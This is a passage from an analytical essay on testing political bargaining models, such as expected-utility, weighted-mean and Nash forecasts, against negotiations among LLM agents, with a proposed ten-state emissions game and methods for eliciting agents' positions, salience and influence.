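Green's own experiments suggest role-playing as a rival that involves no formula. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, described six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a fight over revenue in American football, to people who were unlikely to recognize them. Some participants judged what the parties would decide, others acted out the conflict in the parties' roles, and 21 game theorists made forecasts in whatever way they thought best. Role-playing predicted the right decision 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the game theorists and 28 percent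 for unaided judgement.

The gap also appeared in a second study of eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) found that 62 percent of the role-play forecasts were accurate, compared with 31 percent for game theorists and 32 percent for students who used their own judgement.

These results don't count directly against the expected-utility model, because Green tested how game theorists handle a practical problem, not a particular algorithm. But they matter for predicting LLM agents, because anyone can ask an LLM to play a role. An experimenter who can't rehearse with the actual agents can give another LLM a guessed mandate and have it play their part, much as Green's participants played nurses and managers. Nobody knows how well such stand-ins would predict other LLM agents. A fair comparison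 would give the stand-ins the same information as the formal models.

### The European Union test

The most useful public comparison of formal models uses laws that the European Union was negotiating in 1999 and 2000. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, describes the data. Researchers interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly officials who had followed the talks, about 66 proposals containing 162 disputed issues. For each issue, the experts put the two most extreme parties at 0 and 100, placed the others between them and rated how much each party cared about the issue. Where possible, the researchers held the interviews before the final decision, so that the experts couldn't adjust the positions to fit the result.

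The outcome is on the same scale, so an error of 20 is a fifth of the distance between the two extremes. The figures below, except those in the last row, come from the version of Bueno de Mesquita's test that gives every party equal influence.

| Forecast | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility model | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Weighted median | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| Weighted mean | 14.4 | 22.5 |
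| Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 model | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| Nash bargaining solution with salience | not reported | 19.5 |

The expected-utility model has the largest errors in the table. Although it includes challenges, coalitions and risk exponents, its predictions were further from the outcome than the weighted mean, a simple average. In 2006, the political scientist Christopher Achen found that the weighted mean did about as well as, or better than, every more complex model in an earlier comparison on the same issues.

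The mean errors are much higher than the median errors because a minority of forecasts were far off. On 33 of the 162 issues, the parties held only the positions 0 and 100, so a model that predicted the wrong side could miss by the full 100 points.

Whether the 2011 model beats the weighted mean depends on whether we compare median or mean errors, and on how the forecaster measures influence. When all members have equal influence, the model's median error is 1.7 points lower than the weighted mean's, but its mean error is 0.3 points higher. Bueno de Mesquita ran the test again with an index of voting power on the issues that did not require unanimity. The model's median error rose to 16.2, while the weighted mean's fell slightly to 14.0. The weighted mean also had the lower mean error, 23.7 against 25.8. He prefers equal influence because he thinks EU members treat each other with roughly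 equal respect, and he notes that it generally fits the outcomes better. That may well be true of the EU, but the choice reverses the ranking on median error, so a tester of LLM agents would have to fix the influence measure in advance too.

Neither article reports the error of a forecaster who answers 50 every time. If outcomes were spread evenly over the scale, that error would average 25. The real outcomes may not have been spread evenly, so the figure isn't directly comparable. But the forecast takes no effort to make, and any new test should include it.

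### The Nash bargaining solution

A version of the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, has the lowest mean error in the table. It predicts the settlement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is its utility from the settlement minus its utility from its fallback.

Suppose only the research and product agents are bargaining, with positions of 80 and 20. Each values a settlement at 100 minus its distance from that agent's position, and having no agreement is worth 0 to both. At 50, each gains 70, and multiplying their gains gives 70 × 70 = 4,900. Every other settlement gives less, so the forecast is 50. Now suppose the product team could rent machines elsewhere if the talks failed, which makes its fallback worth 40. Multiplying the gains at 50 now gives 70 × 30 = 2,100, but at 30 it gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, the maximum. The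 better fallback moves the forecast by 20 points, although neither position has changed.

A forecaster can give a party more weight by raising its gain to a power. If research has twice the weight of product, and both fallbacks are again worth 0, the forecaster maximizes research's gain squared times product's gain, and the forecast rises from 50 to 73.3.

This model's forecast approaches a simple average as failure to agree becomes worse for everyone. That average is the weighted mean if each party's loss grows with the square of its distance from the settlement, and the weighted median if the loss grows in proportion to the distance. The weighted mean may therefore do well in the EU partly because members so strongly want to avoid ending up with no law at all.

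Schneider and colleagues, however, assumed that if talks failed, each party's position would be equally likely to prevail, rather than using the legal status quo as the fallback. The version of their model that used only the parties' positions had a mean error of 21.0. Adding salience reduced it to 19.5, while weighting the parties by voting power instead raised it to 25.5. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the positions. A forecast from the position column alone should be one of the rivals for the budget meeting, since the salience and influence columns take more work to fill in and might add little.

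The ranking changes if only exact hits count. The version with voting power matched the outcome almost exactly on 58 of the 162 issues, compared with 31 for the salience version. The plain median matched on 54, partly because it always falls on a position that somebody holds. A model that favours compromise usually comes close to the outcome but seldom matches it exactly, so Feder's bull's-eye rate is a poor guide to the average size of a model's errors. Even with a margin of ten points, no version was right on half of the issues, far below the CIA's 90 percent.

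Schneider and colleagues also disagree with Bueno de Mesquita about the effect of salience. In the expected-utility model, a party that cares more has more weight. Schneider and colleagues argue that such a party is impatient for a result and has to concede more, and they take their model's accuracy as support. This evidence is weak, because the vote-trading model they compare theirs with on this point differs in other ways too. The disagreement is still worth testing on LLM agents, because if agents that care more also concede more, the usual weighted mean gives such agents too much weight.

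The printed formula for the salience version multiplies each party's gain by a number based on salience. Doubling research's gain doubles the product of the gains for every possible settlement, so the best settlement is still 50. On a single issue, weights affect the result only if they are exponents, as in the example above.

### The 2011 model and resolve

Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 model still breaks a negotiation into contests between pairs, with third parties lending support. Each contest is now a sequence of moves, in which one party makes a proposal and the other can accept it or make a counterproposal. If they still differ, either can offer a compromise or try to coerce the other. The coerced party then backs down or resists at some loss of utility.

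Neither party knows what kind of rival it faces. A hawk would rather accept losses to force its rival to give in than compromise, while a dove prefers to compromise. A retaliatory party fights back when a rival tries to coerce it, and a pacific one gives in to avoid further losses. Each party starts by assuming a 0.5 chance that its rival is a hawk and a 0.5 chance that it is retaliatory.

The agents revise their beliefs about each other's type by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the product agent would threaten to block the vote 80 percent of the time if it were a hawk and 20 percent if it were a dove. If it makes the threat, the finance agent's belief that it is a hawk rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.8. These percentages are invented. In the model, they would come from each type's best strategy.

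The model also needs a fourth input, resolve, which the older model lacks. It measures how a party weighs reaching an agreement against holding firm. Confusingly, a party with a resolve of 0 refuses any compromise, and one with a resolve of 100 accepts any deal. *Judging Judgment* calls the same variable flexibility, which is a clearer name. The experimenter can write it into an LLM agent's mandate, for example by telling the finance agent "do not go above 40" or "come back with a deal".

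Unless a party is giving in to coercion, a proposal is credible only if the move it demands, as a percentage of the range between the extreme positions, is smaller than the target's resolve score. If research asks product to move from 20 to 50, which is half of that range, the proposal is credible if product's resolve is 60 but not if it is 40. Each party then moves to the weighted mean of the credible proposals it has received. The forecast is the weighted mean of all credible proposals in the round, smoothed over the rounds just before and after. The model therefore still relies on a weighted mean, but of offers the parties might accept rather than of their opening positions.

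The new model also has a stopping rule, which the reconstruction of the old one lacked. The game ends when the parties' total payoffs or total utility would fall in the next round. But Bueno de Mesquita leaves out the details of other rules, including those that set the costs and change the inputs between rounds, because he thinks other people's rules would probably work as well. A programmer therefore couldn't rebuild the model from the article, though Bueno de Mesquita offered several versions of the software online in 2011.

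He had resolve scores for only nine EU issues, which are separate from the 162. These are the errors on those nine, again with equal influence.

| Forecast | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 model with resolve scores | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 2011 model with every resolve score set to 50 | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| Weighted mean | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| Expected-utility model | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Weighted median | 20.0 | 29.4 |

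With the resolve scores, the 2011 model does best on both measures. Without them, it does worse than the weighted mean, so the game alone didn't produce the improvement. Bueno de Mesquita had to set everyone's resolve to 50 in the larger test of 162 issues, so he can reasonably say that this test handicapped his model.

The nine issues are weak evidence that the 2011 model predicts better than the weighted mean. Its mean error is 2.9 points lower, but the errors vary so much from issue to issue that, on a rough calculation, chance could easily produce a gap of about four points between two equally good methods. Bueno de Mesquita also doesn't say whether the experts scored resolve before they knew the outcomes. If they scored it afterward, they probably remembered governments that gave way as flexible.

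The comparison is also uneven because the 2011 model used each party's resolve score and the weighted mean did not. A fairer rival would be a mean that gives stubborn parties more weight, for instance by multiplying influence and salience by 100 minus the resolve score. If that mean predicted as well as the 2011 model, the improvement would come from the extra input, and the model's hawks, doves and updated beliefs would be unnecessary.

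Bueno de Mesquita also tested his own model, with rules he had written himself, on negotiations whose outcomes were already known. This doesn't justify dismissing the result, and he did publish the tests in which the weighted mean did better. But outsiders would have to repeat the result on new cases, and no independent test of the 2011 model with resolve data appears to have been published since.

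### Cooperation and coercion

Bueno de Mesquita attributes the weighted mean's success to the setting. EU members regularly trade favours, and he expects both of his models to do less well under those conditions. If he is right, strategic models should do better on the EU issues where members trade favours least.

He picked out two such groups, which overlap. One contains 37 issues with no earlier policy to fall back on, and the other contains 111 issues that were new rather than amendments to existing law. The table gives mean errors at equal influence.

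| Issues | 2011 model | Weighted mean | Expected-utility model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 with no earlier policy | 16.9 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| 111 new issues | 23.4 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 30.2 |

The results fit the pattern Bueno de Mesquita expected, but only faintly. The 2011 model leads by 2.5 points on the 37 issues and by 0.4 on the 111. On the 37, the plain weighted median has a lower median error than either of them, at 5.0. Bueno de Mesquita also ran a statistical procedure that keeps only the forecasts that help explain the outcomes. It kept the 2011 model for both groups and the weighted mean for the full set. However, such a procedure can keep one forecast and drop another that is almost as good. The expected-utility model trails the weighted mean in every row, including the one that should suit it best.

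Some independent evidence suggests that pressure changes how the EU bargains. In *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, Finke and Bailer applied three established bargaining models to the reforms that followed the eurozone crisis. They found that market pressure mattered particularly at the height of the crisis and weakened the debtor countries. This supports the idea that the setting matters, but it doesn't show that either of Bueno de Mesquita's models would have forecast the reforms better than an average.

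The budget meeting, with its existing figure to fall back on and its monthly repetition, looks more like the club. This evidence suggests that the weighted mean will predict the outcome better than the expected-utility model, so it is the benchmark. If it did predict better, the agents would be settling roughly as EU governments do, by compromising according to each party's weight. If the 2011 model predicted better only when the agents could block or punish each other, that would suggest they respond to threats, which an operator would want to know before giving them the means to make any. However, a model can also fit for the wrong reason. For example, when failure is disastrous for everyone, the Nash solution and the weighted mean can give nearly the same number.

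In the EU data too, the 2011 model and the weighted mean made the same forecast on 63 of the 162 issues, so those issues can't show which is more accurate. Researchers can't change the EU's disputes, but in an experiment they can choose the LLM agents' positions, fallbacks and voting rule so that the models' forecasts differ.

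## Designing a negotiation on which the model can be tested

An experimenter can spoil the test by choosing rules that break the model's assumptions, because a bad forecast then reveals little about the agents. Rules that impose the model's answer, for example by adopting the median position whenever talks fail, make a good forecast just as uninformative.

### The rules of bargaining

The expected-utility model deals with one issue at a time, so trades across issues can make its forecast wrong. Suppose the four budget agents also have to choose a week for a maintenance shutdown. The product agent might accept 60 percent for training if the shutdown avoids its launch week. The forecast for the training share would then be too low, even though every input for that issue was correct. With two or more issues, there is also usually no position that beats all others the way the weighted median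 does on a single scale.

A first test should have the agents settle only one number. They might still promise each other support at a later meeting, so each run should be a one-off, with agents that remember nothing from other runs.

Every agent should be able to propose a figure, because a sole proposer can prevent a vote on the weighted median. In one game in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, a representative asked for a plan that would have benefited all three groups, but the proposer put a different plan to the vote and everyone got the fallback. Collecting all the proposals before revealing any also helps, because the parties in the model make their offers simultaneously.

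The voting rule closest to the model is a majority of weighted votes. The emissions dispute shows how much a different rule can change the outcome. The ten states' influence figures match their shares of the 63 votes in the Council of Ministers when the European Community had ten members. Germany, France, Italy and the UK had 10 votes each, Luxembourg had 2, and the rest had 3 or 5. The states with positions of four and seven years had 33 votes together, enough to adopt seven years by simple majority.

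A qualified majority, however, required 45 votes, so any group with 19 could block a proposal. The states at four years, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg, had 20 votes. The other six had 43, and needed only Luxembourg's two to overrule the remaining three. Luxembourg could therefore have decided the matter, although it has less than 1 percent of the total weight in the model. Unanimity gives all ten states a veto.

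The experimenter must also specify what each agent gets if the talks fail. The older expected-utility model doesn't account for this fallback, so the fairest first test makes failure at least as bad as any agreement for every agent. In later runs, the experimenter can improve one agent's fallback, which should change the Nash bargaining solution's forecast but not the expected-utility model's.

### What the agents know and are told

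The expected-utility model computes each party's prospects from every party's position, salience and influence, so all the agents should see these numbers. If preferences were secret, the agents would have to guess them, which the model doesn't account for. But in the 2011 model the parties are unsure of each other's type, so a test of that model should keep each agent's willingness to compromise private.

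What the agents remember should match the model being tested. In the older model, only positions carry over between rounds, so an agent that sees just the latest positions fits it best. In the 2011 model, parties learn from past moves, so agents need a full record. Memory may also change how LLM agents bargain, so it should be the same in every run.

The experimenter has to fix the number of rounds in advance, and there is no obvious number to choose. *Digital Pantheon*, which simulates talks among Flemish parties, used four because further rounds added little in preliminary runs. The experimenter also has to decide how much of the negotiation counts as one round of the model. A natural choice is one turn for every agent.

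Expected-utility models assume that agents are self-interested, but an agent's instructions can make it act otherwise. *Digital Pantheon* argues that training makes chatbots too neutral and agreeable to stay partisan, so its researchers retrained a model on each party's manifesto. A simpler option is to give each agent a payoff to maximize and not mention fairness or compromise in its instructions.

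The experimenter also needs a rule for setting opening positions, and can either assign the opening demands or let the agents choose them and then record them before making the forecast. An agent's demands can differ from its needs. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), a simulated government bureau run by the language model Gemma-4-12B often asked a committee for more than twice the money its policy required. A forecaster who used the bureau's real needs as its opening position would have started from the wrong number.

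The first tests should use the same LLM for every role. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, mixed GPT-4 agents with weaker GPT-3.5 agents and found that GPT-4 could earn more in the same role. With mixed models, a party could seem more influential just because its model is more skilful. Mixed groups are still worth testing later, since agents from different firms will often run on different models.

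### The scoreable games

Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted a classroom exercise into what is probably the best-known test of LLM negotiation with more than two parties. Six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project, such as an airport. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total that it will accept.

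One party leads the project and opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns in all, each seeing only the last six contributions and its own notes on what to try next. At the end, the project leader names a final deal. It passes if it meets the minimums of at least five of the six parties, including the leader and the party that provides the budget. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 deals pass, and 12 of those meet the minimums of all six parties.

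With the best prompt, GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81 percent of games and a deal acceptable to all six parties in 33 percent. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the work with other models. Two small DeepSeek reasoning models did better, reaching passing deals in 90 and 95 percent of games and deals acceptable to all six parties in 65 and 55 percent.

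They also wrote a simple program that adjusts one issue at a time, in random order, until a deal meets its party's minimum. It satisfied all six parties in 47 percent of games, more often than GPT-4 did. So a high success rate doesn't require much skill at bargaining.

Comparisons between models were unreliable. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 percent of the basic games and none of the games in another scenario, while GPT-4o mini scored 55 percent in both. GPT-4o mini's success rate also ranged from 5 to 65 percent depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for, and it was highest when the prompt asked for none of the optional ones. With 20 games per setting, a success rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences, but not Mistral-Small's drop from 80 percent to zero.

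Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also checked whether the agents were reaching deals at one party's expense. They tracked the lowest score of any party and the product of all the scores. Both followed much the same pattern as the total score, which is some evidence that no single party was losing out so that the others could gain.

The original code had faults that affect anyone who reuses it. If an agent left out a formatting tag, the program showed its private notes to the other agents. If the leader's final deal was unreadable, the program counted an earlier deal instead, which inflated the success rate. The scenarios also vary less than they seem to. All five original games concern construction projects, and so did all ten new ones that the replicators generated with the original prompt.

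The agents' default instructions are to compromise, and changing them had a large but uneven effect. When all six agents were told to be greedy instead, success fell from 81 to 26 percent for GPT-4 and from 85 to 15 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, but only from 55 to 50 percent for GPT-4o mini. Researchers testing self-interested agents should therefore expect more failed talks than the default results suggest.

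To test a political model, an experimenter would have to change the game substantially. The published success rates record whether the agents reached any passing deal, whereas the political models predict which deal they will reach. The agents also never vote, because the program determines whether the final deal passes by comparing it with their minimum scores. The experimenter could fix four of the issues, leave one numerical issue open, such as the size of the project, and let every agent propose and vote. The open issue would need a finer scale, because with five options a random guess is right a fifth of the time. The minimum scores are worth keeping because they give each party a known fallback.

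### The climate benchmark

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents games in which players build an agreement through a series of commitments they can't withdraw. Each player has a list of actions it can commit to. Players take turns picking a partner and offering a deal, which the partner accepts or rejects. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and the players receive their payoffs only at the end.

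Five of the games come from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise in which participants role-played countries. An LLM extracted each party's goals from the papers. In the published results, however, the players are solvers rather than LLMs. These solvers are programs that estimate how good each partial agreement will turn out to be.

No solver was best in all the games. In the five climate games, a solver that assumed other players would carry out credible threats raised the players' combined payoff by 26.6 points compared with no negotiation. The combined payoff fell by 82.7 points with a solver that assumed all desirable goals would be met anyway. In large artificial games, two programs that learned from experience did worse than no negotiation.

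The pairwise talks and open preferences suit the expected-utility model, but the binding commitments don't, because parties in the model can move in either direction from one round to the next. The negotiation also lacks the scale of positions that the model needs. An experimenter could create one by putting the commitments in a fixed order and letting the parties bargain over how many to adopt. A party that gains once the first four are adopted, but loses if all eight are, would want to stop somewhere between four and seven.

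LLM agents could replace the solvers in such a game. For small games, Benac and colleagues can compute exactly what self-interested players would earn under the game's rules. If a modified game stayed small enough for that calculation, the experimenter could compare the agents with both the political forecast and ideal play.

### Simulations of real committees

Simulating a real committee also lets the experimenter compare the agents with people who faced the same decision. Le and colleagues cite a review in which 15 of 35 studies of simulated agents relied only on subjective judgements of realism. Such judgements can miss errors. In Le and colleagues' own simulation, the Nvidia and Microsoft agents proposed a partnership with each other, which sounds plausible, but according to the records each company had made its own commitment to a federal programme.

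A simulation of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, comes closest to meeting a political model's requirements. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) had GPT-4o play the twelve voting members at 218 meetings from 2000 to 2026. The agents first discuss the economy without naming a rate and then state the rates they favour. The chair proposes a rate, and it passes unless a majority dissents.

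The simulated rate was off by 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on average, while a forecast of no change was off by 12.6. At the 74 meetings where the committee changed the rate, the simulation was off by 12.8 and the no-change forecast by 37.0.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also fed the agents' initial opinions into a voting formula with no discussion. In the formula, the chair proposes the median opinion, and members accept it if it is close enough to their own. The formula was off by 7.5 basis points, slightly less than the full simulation. So the discussion didn't make the forecasts more accurate, though removing it increased dissent by about 40 percent.

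This comes close to the missing test of a political model on LLM agents, but the published errors measure how far each method's rate was from the real committee's. Two methods can both miss by eight points in opposite directions, so similar errors don't show that the formula predicts what the agents do. Testing that requires comparing the formula's rate with the rate the agents chose at each meeting.

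Some features of the simulation would have to change first. If the chair's proposal fails, the program adopts the median of the members' preferred rates, so a median forecast is then right by construction. Kazinnik and Sinclair also set the threshold for dissent so that the agents would disagree about as often as real members do. And the members often want nearly the same rate, so any reasonable model will make nearly the same forecast. A more divided committee would be more useful. When Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the twelve members with historical supporters of either high or low rates, the two final rates in an imagined downturn with high inflation differed by 1.68 percentage points.

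The researchers also tested whether the simulation was reproducing memorized decisions. GPT-4o could recall the decision at 97.2 percent of the meetings, but the simulation's average error was similar before and after the end of the model's training data, at 8.2 and 9.1 basis points. Only 22 meetings fall in the later period. Still, nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose decisions GPT-4o could recall. It should have got those right if it had been copying from memory.

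Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) simulated the same committee in *FedSight AI* and report 93.75 percent accuracy for 2023 and 2024, which equals 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. The committee left rates unchanged at nine of the 16, so forecasting no change every time would have been 56 percent accurate.

Other simulations have known outcomes but no convenient scale. In *Digital Pantheon*, three parties negotiated a government programme on 22 topics. About 46 percent of the provisions they agreed on appeared at least partly in the real 2019 agreement, but only 10 percent appeared in full. Finance and the budget, which would be the easiest issues to place on a scale, matched worst because the agents tended to invent amounts, percentages and deadlines. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* covers two-party coalitions in six countries, so neither side has a third party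 to win over.

At the 2025 conference of the European Political Science Association, Arnold and colleagues presented a plan to simulate European Parliament committees. The abstract reports no results. Public briefings give the parties' positions, and live streams of the meetings show how the talks went. Using this material would require experts to place each disputed passage on a scale, as they did for the 162 EU issues. LLM agents could also negotiate those 162 issues directly.

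*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2026) and *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025), which covers the UN Security Council, are less suitable because they use language models to predict votes on proposals that are already written, with no bargaining over the content.

### A recommended design

The ten-state emissions dispute is a good first test because it has a single scale, enough parties to form coalitions, published inputs and a real settlement. The table shows how to convert it into a game for LLM agents. Delays are measured in months, each agent has the votes its state had in the old Council, and its stake in the outcome is set to its state's salience.

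| State | Votes | Opening position | Stake | Points at 84 months | Points at 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 | 48 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 48 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Denmark | 3 | 48 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 48 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Greece | 5 | 84 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| Belgium | 5 | 84 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Ireland | 3 | 84 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| UK | 10 | 120 | 90 | 45 | 90 |
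| France | 10 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Italy | 10 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

The rules are:

1. Ten copies of one LLM play the ten roles. They have neutral names and negotiate the start date of a fictional packaging rule, anywhere from 48 to 120 months away.
2. Every agent sees all the positions, votes and stakes, and the full record of the current talks except other agents' private messages.
3. An agent earns its stake × (1 − distance from its opening position ÷ 72). If there is no agreement, everyone earns 0.
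4. Each agent has instructions to finish with as many points as it can. It argues for its opening position in the first round and may change its position after that.
5. There are eight rounds. In each one, the agents write their messages, public or private, and may nominate a figure. The program delivers everything at once.
6. The program then draws one nominated figure at random for a vote against the current figure. A majority of the votes cast decides, and a tie keeps the current figure. At the start, the current option is no agreement.
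7. Every message, nomination and ballot costs one point.
8. The option in place after the eighth round is the result.

The charge in rule 7 gives salience a practical effect. Multiplying all of an agent's points by ten doesn't change which settlements it prefers, so without the charge the stakes might make no difference. With it, Denmark has reason to campaign, because the difference between 48 and 84 months is worth 50 points to it. Ireland gains only five points from 84 months instead of 120, so it has reason to save its effort. That could change the result, because 84 months beats 120 by 33 votes to 30 if every agent votes for the figure closer to its own position, but the vote is tied if Ireland abstains.

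The rival forecasts differ enough to be tested against each other. The weighted median is 84 months, the weighted mean is 89, and the reconstruction by Scholz and colleagues gives 101 after one round and 119 after two. The real states settled on 106 months, which is a useful comparison with human bargaining, but the forecasts have to be scored against the agents' own agreement.

The experimenter should repeat the game with the same votes but with Greece's stake at 60 instead of 70, which moves the weighted median from 84 to 120. If the agents' settlement rose by a similar amount, that would be strong evidence for the way the model combines influence and salience.

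Another version should let agents punish each other, because Bueno de Mesquita designed the model for bargaining under threat. An agent could give up two of its own points to take points from a rival, one for each vote the agent holds, so Germany could take ten and Luxembourg two. If the expected-utility model does better in this version than in the basic one, coercion is the likely reason.

The LLM should pass two checks before the talks begin. The first is whether it can work out its own interests, which the experimenter can test by asking which of two settlements earns it more points. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* required 23 correct decisions out of 24 and rejected a smaller model that got 22. The experimenter should also ask the LLM how the real emissions dispute ended, since the inputs and the outcome are both published and it may have seen them in training.

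The prompts should contain no example settlements, because a suggested outcome can influence the agents. When Kazinnik and Sinclair told every member of their simulated committee that the president wanted a rate one percentage point lower, the committee's chosen rate moved about a tenth of the way towards the one he wanted, although the message contained no economic information. A demand for a higher rate had a similar effect in the other direction. The agents' knowledge of the real countries and issue may also affect the settlement, so the game should be run once with those included. If the settlement changes, the agents are drawing on what they know about Germany or car emissions as well as on the numbers in the table.

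## Measuring an LLM agent's position, salience and influence

In the ten-state game, the experimenter writes every number in the table and can copy them straight into the forecasting model. Copying takes little work and stops anyone from adjusting the inputs after seeing the result. But it assumes that each agent holds the position in its mandate, works as hard as its stake implies and has only the influence that its votes give it. The experimenter can instead elicit the inputs, working them out from each agent's answers and choices.

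A forecaster needs both methods. When the agents belong to other firms, their mandates are usually private, so elicitation may be the only option. When the mandate is available, elicitation shows whether the agent is following it.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) measured how closely agents follow their instructions. They wrote 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about one's own earnings, and gave them to three LLMs with about 30 billion parameters each. The LLMs then played three games with a scripted partner, where the best moves for money, equality and the environment often differed. The researchers used the LLMs' moves to estimate how much weight each agent gave each goal.

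The estimated weights followed the intended ones closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 across the games. But the agents handled extreme priorities better than intermediate ones. Where the instructions implied a weight of 1/3 on earnings, the average estimate was 0.471, and where they implied 1/2, it was 0.484. The same instruction could also produce different behaviour in different games. Agents whose only goal was to protect the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another. Part of that gap may arise because restraint in the second game could both protect the environment and raise the agent's own earnings, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

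So in the budget meeting, "as much for training as possible" is probably a safer instruction than "60, to leave room for testing new models". Abels and colleagues described the priorities in words, but the ten-state game gives each agent a payoff formula, which should leave less room for interpretation.

### Position

An experimenter can find the settlement an agent likes best by looking for two settlements it likes equally. Suppose the experimenter asks an agent in the budget meeting to choose between 20 percent for training and a higher figure, then gradually raises the higher figure. The agent prefers 60 to 20, picks 20 and 70 equally often, and prefers 20 to 80. If the agent dislikes a figure that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount, its preferred figure is 45 percent, halfway between 20 and 70.

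The estimate of the agent's best point changes if its losses are not symmetric. Suppose the agent loses twice as much for each point below its best point as for each point above. Its best point is then 36.7, where the losses at 20 and 70 are about equal: 2 × (36.7 − 20) ≈ 70 − 36.7. One more question can distinguish the two cases, because the agent with symmetric losses should be indifferent between 30 and 60, and the other between 30 and 50.

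An agent's position is its opening demand, which can differ from its best point. An agent whose best point is 45 might open at 60 to leave room for concessions, and the forecaster should then enter 60. The simplest way to measure the opening demand is to run only the opening round, perhaps twenty times, and take the median. The best point is still useful for interpreting what happens next. If the talks end at 45, the agent has got exactly what it wanted, but the expected-utility model counts the result as a 15-point loss.

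The weighted median also requires that each agent like a settlement less the further it is from the agent's position. An experimenter can check this by having the agent compare pairs of settlements. Eleven settlements, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, make 55 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times in each order takes 1,100 questions per agent, which is practical with an LLM but not with a minister.

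### Salience

Trades between issues show how much an agent cares about each. If it will give up 10 points on issue A to gain 5 on issue B, it weights B twice as heavily as A. Negotiation software usually scales such weights to add up to 1, which here gives 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. LLMs can also estimate another negotiator's weights from its offers, as Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*.

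These weights compare issues for a single agent, while the forecasting models compare how much different agents care about the same issue. Salience in these models also reflects attention and effort. A minister who attends every meeting on car emissions neglects other crises to do so. An LLM agent with nothing else to do gives up nothing by taking part, so by that measure all such agents have the same salience.

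Limiting the number of messages each agent can send makes attention scarce again. Suppose each of the four budget agents has ten messages to divide between the training share and the date of a maintenance shutdown. If the product agent uses eight of them on the training share and the finance agent uses two, their saliences for that issue are 80 and 20. The comparison is fair only if all the agents have the same message limit and the same other issue to discuss. The experimenter should count the messages in separate pilot runs, because the negotiation being forecast hasn't happened yet.

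In the ten-state game, the one-point charge for each action is meant to serve the same purpose. If Ireland still campaigns as hard as Denmark in the pilot runs, the stakes are not a good measure of salience, and the forecaster should enter the same salience for every state. Equal salience barely changes the weighted mean, which rises from 89 months to 90. But it makes the version with a lower stake for Greece pointless, because the weighted median is then 84 months in both versions. A ten-point difference in Greece's stake may also be too small to affect how many messages an LLM sends, so the pilot runs should include both versions.

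### Influence

An agent's influence has two parts, the formal power the rules give it and its ability to persuade. The Banzhaf index measures formal power by counting how often a party's support turns a losing group into a winning one. The number of votes a party holds is a more obvious measure, but it can be misleading. In the ten-state game, a majority requires 32 of the 63 votes. For each state, the other nine can form 512 different groups, including the empty one. Germany's ten votes are decisive for 188 of these groups. Denmark's three votes are decisive for 44, the same number as Luxembourg's two, so Denmark's extra vote gives it no more formal power by this measure.

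Votes are still a better input than the Banzhaf index for the expected-utility model, which already uses the states' positions to work out who would support whom. The index treats every group of states as equally likely, even one that unites Germany and the UK against the states whose positions lie between theirs. Entering the index would therefore count coalitions twice, once without considering what the states want.

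*Digital Pantheon* used the index in its simulation of Flemish coalition talks. The largest party's agent drafted the agreement and received every party's index. To measure each party's influence on the result, the researchers gave it three points for each of its manifesto commitments that survived intact, two for each weakened commitment and one for each contribution to a joint compromise.

| Party | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence points |
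|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

The influence shares are more equal than the seat shares. One possible reason is that each of the three parties could have brought the coalition down, since together they had 70 of the 124 seats in parliament and no two had the 63 needed for a majority. But the scores don't measure formal power alone. The drafter knew the indices and came from the largest party, and a clause on animal welfare counts as much as one on education.

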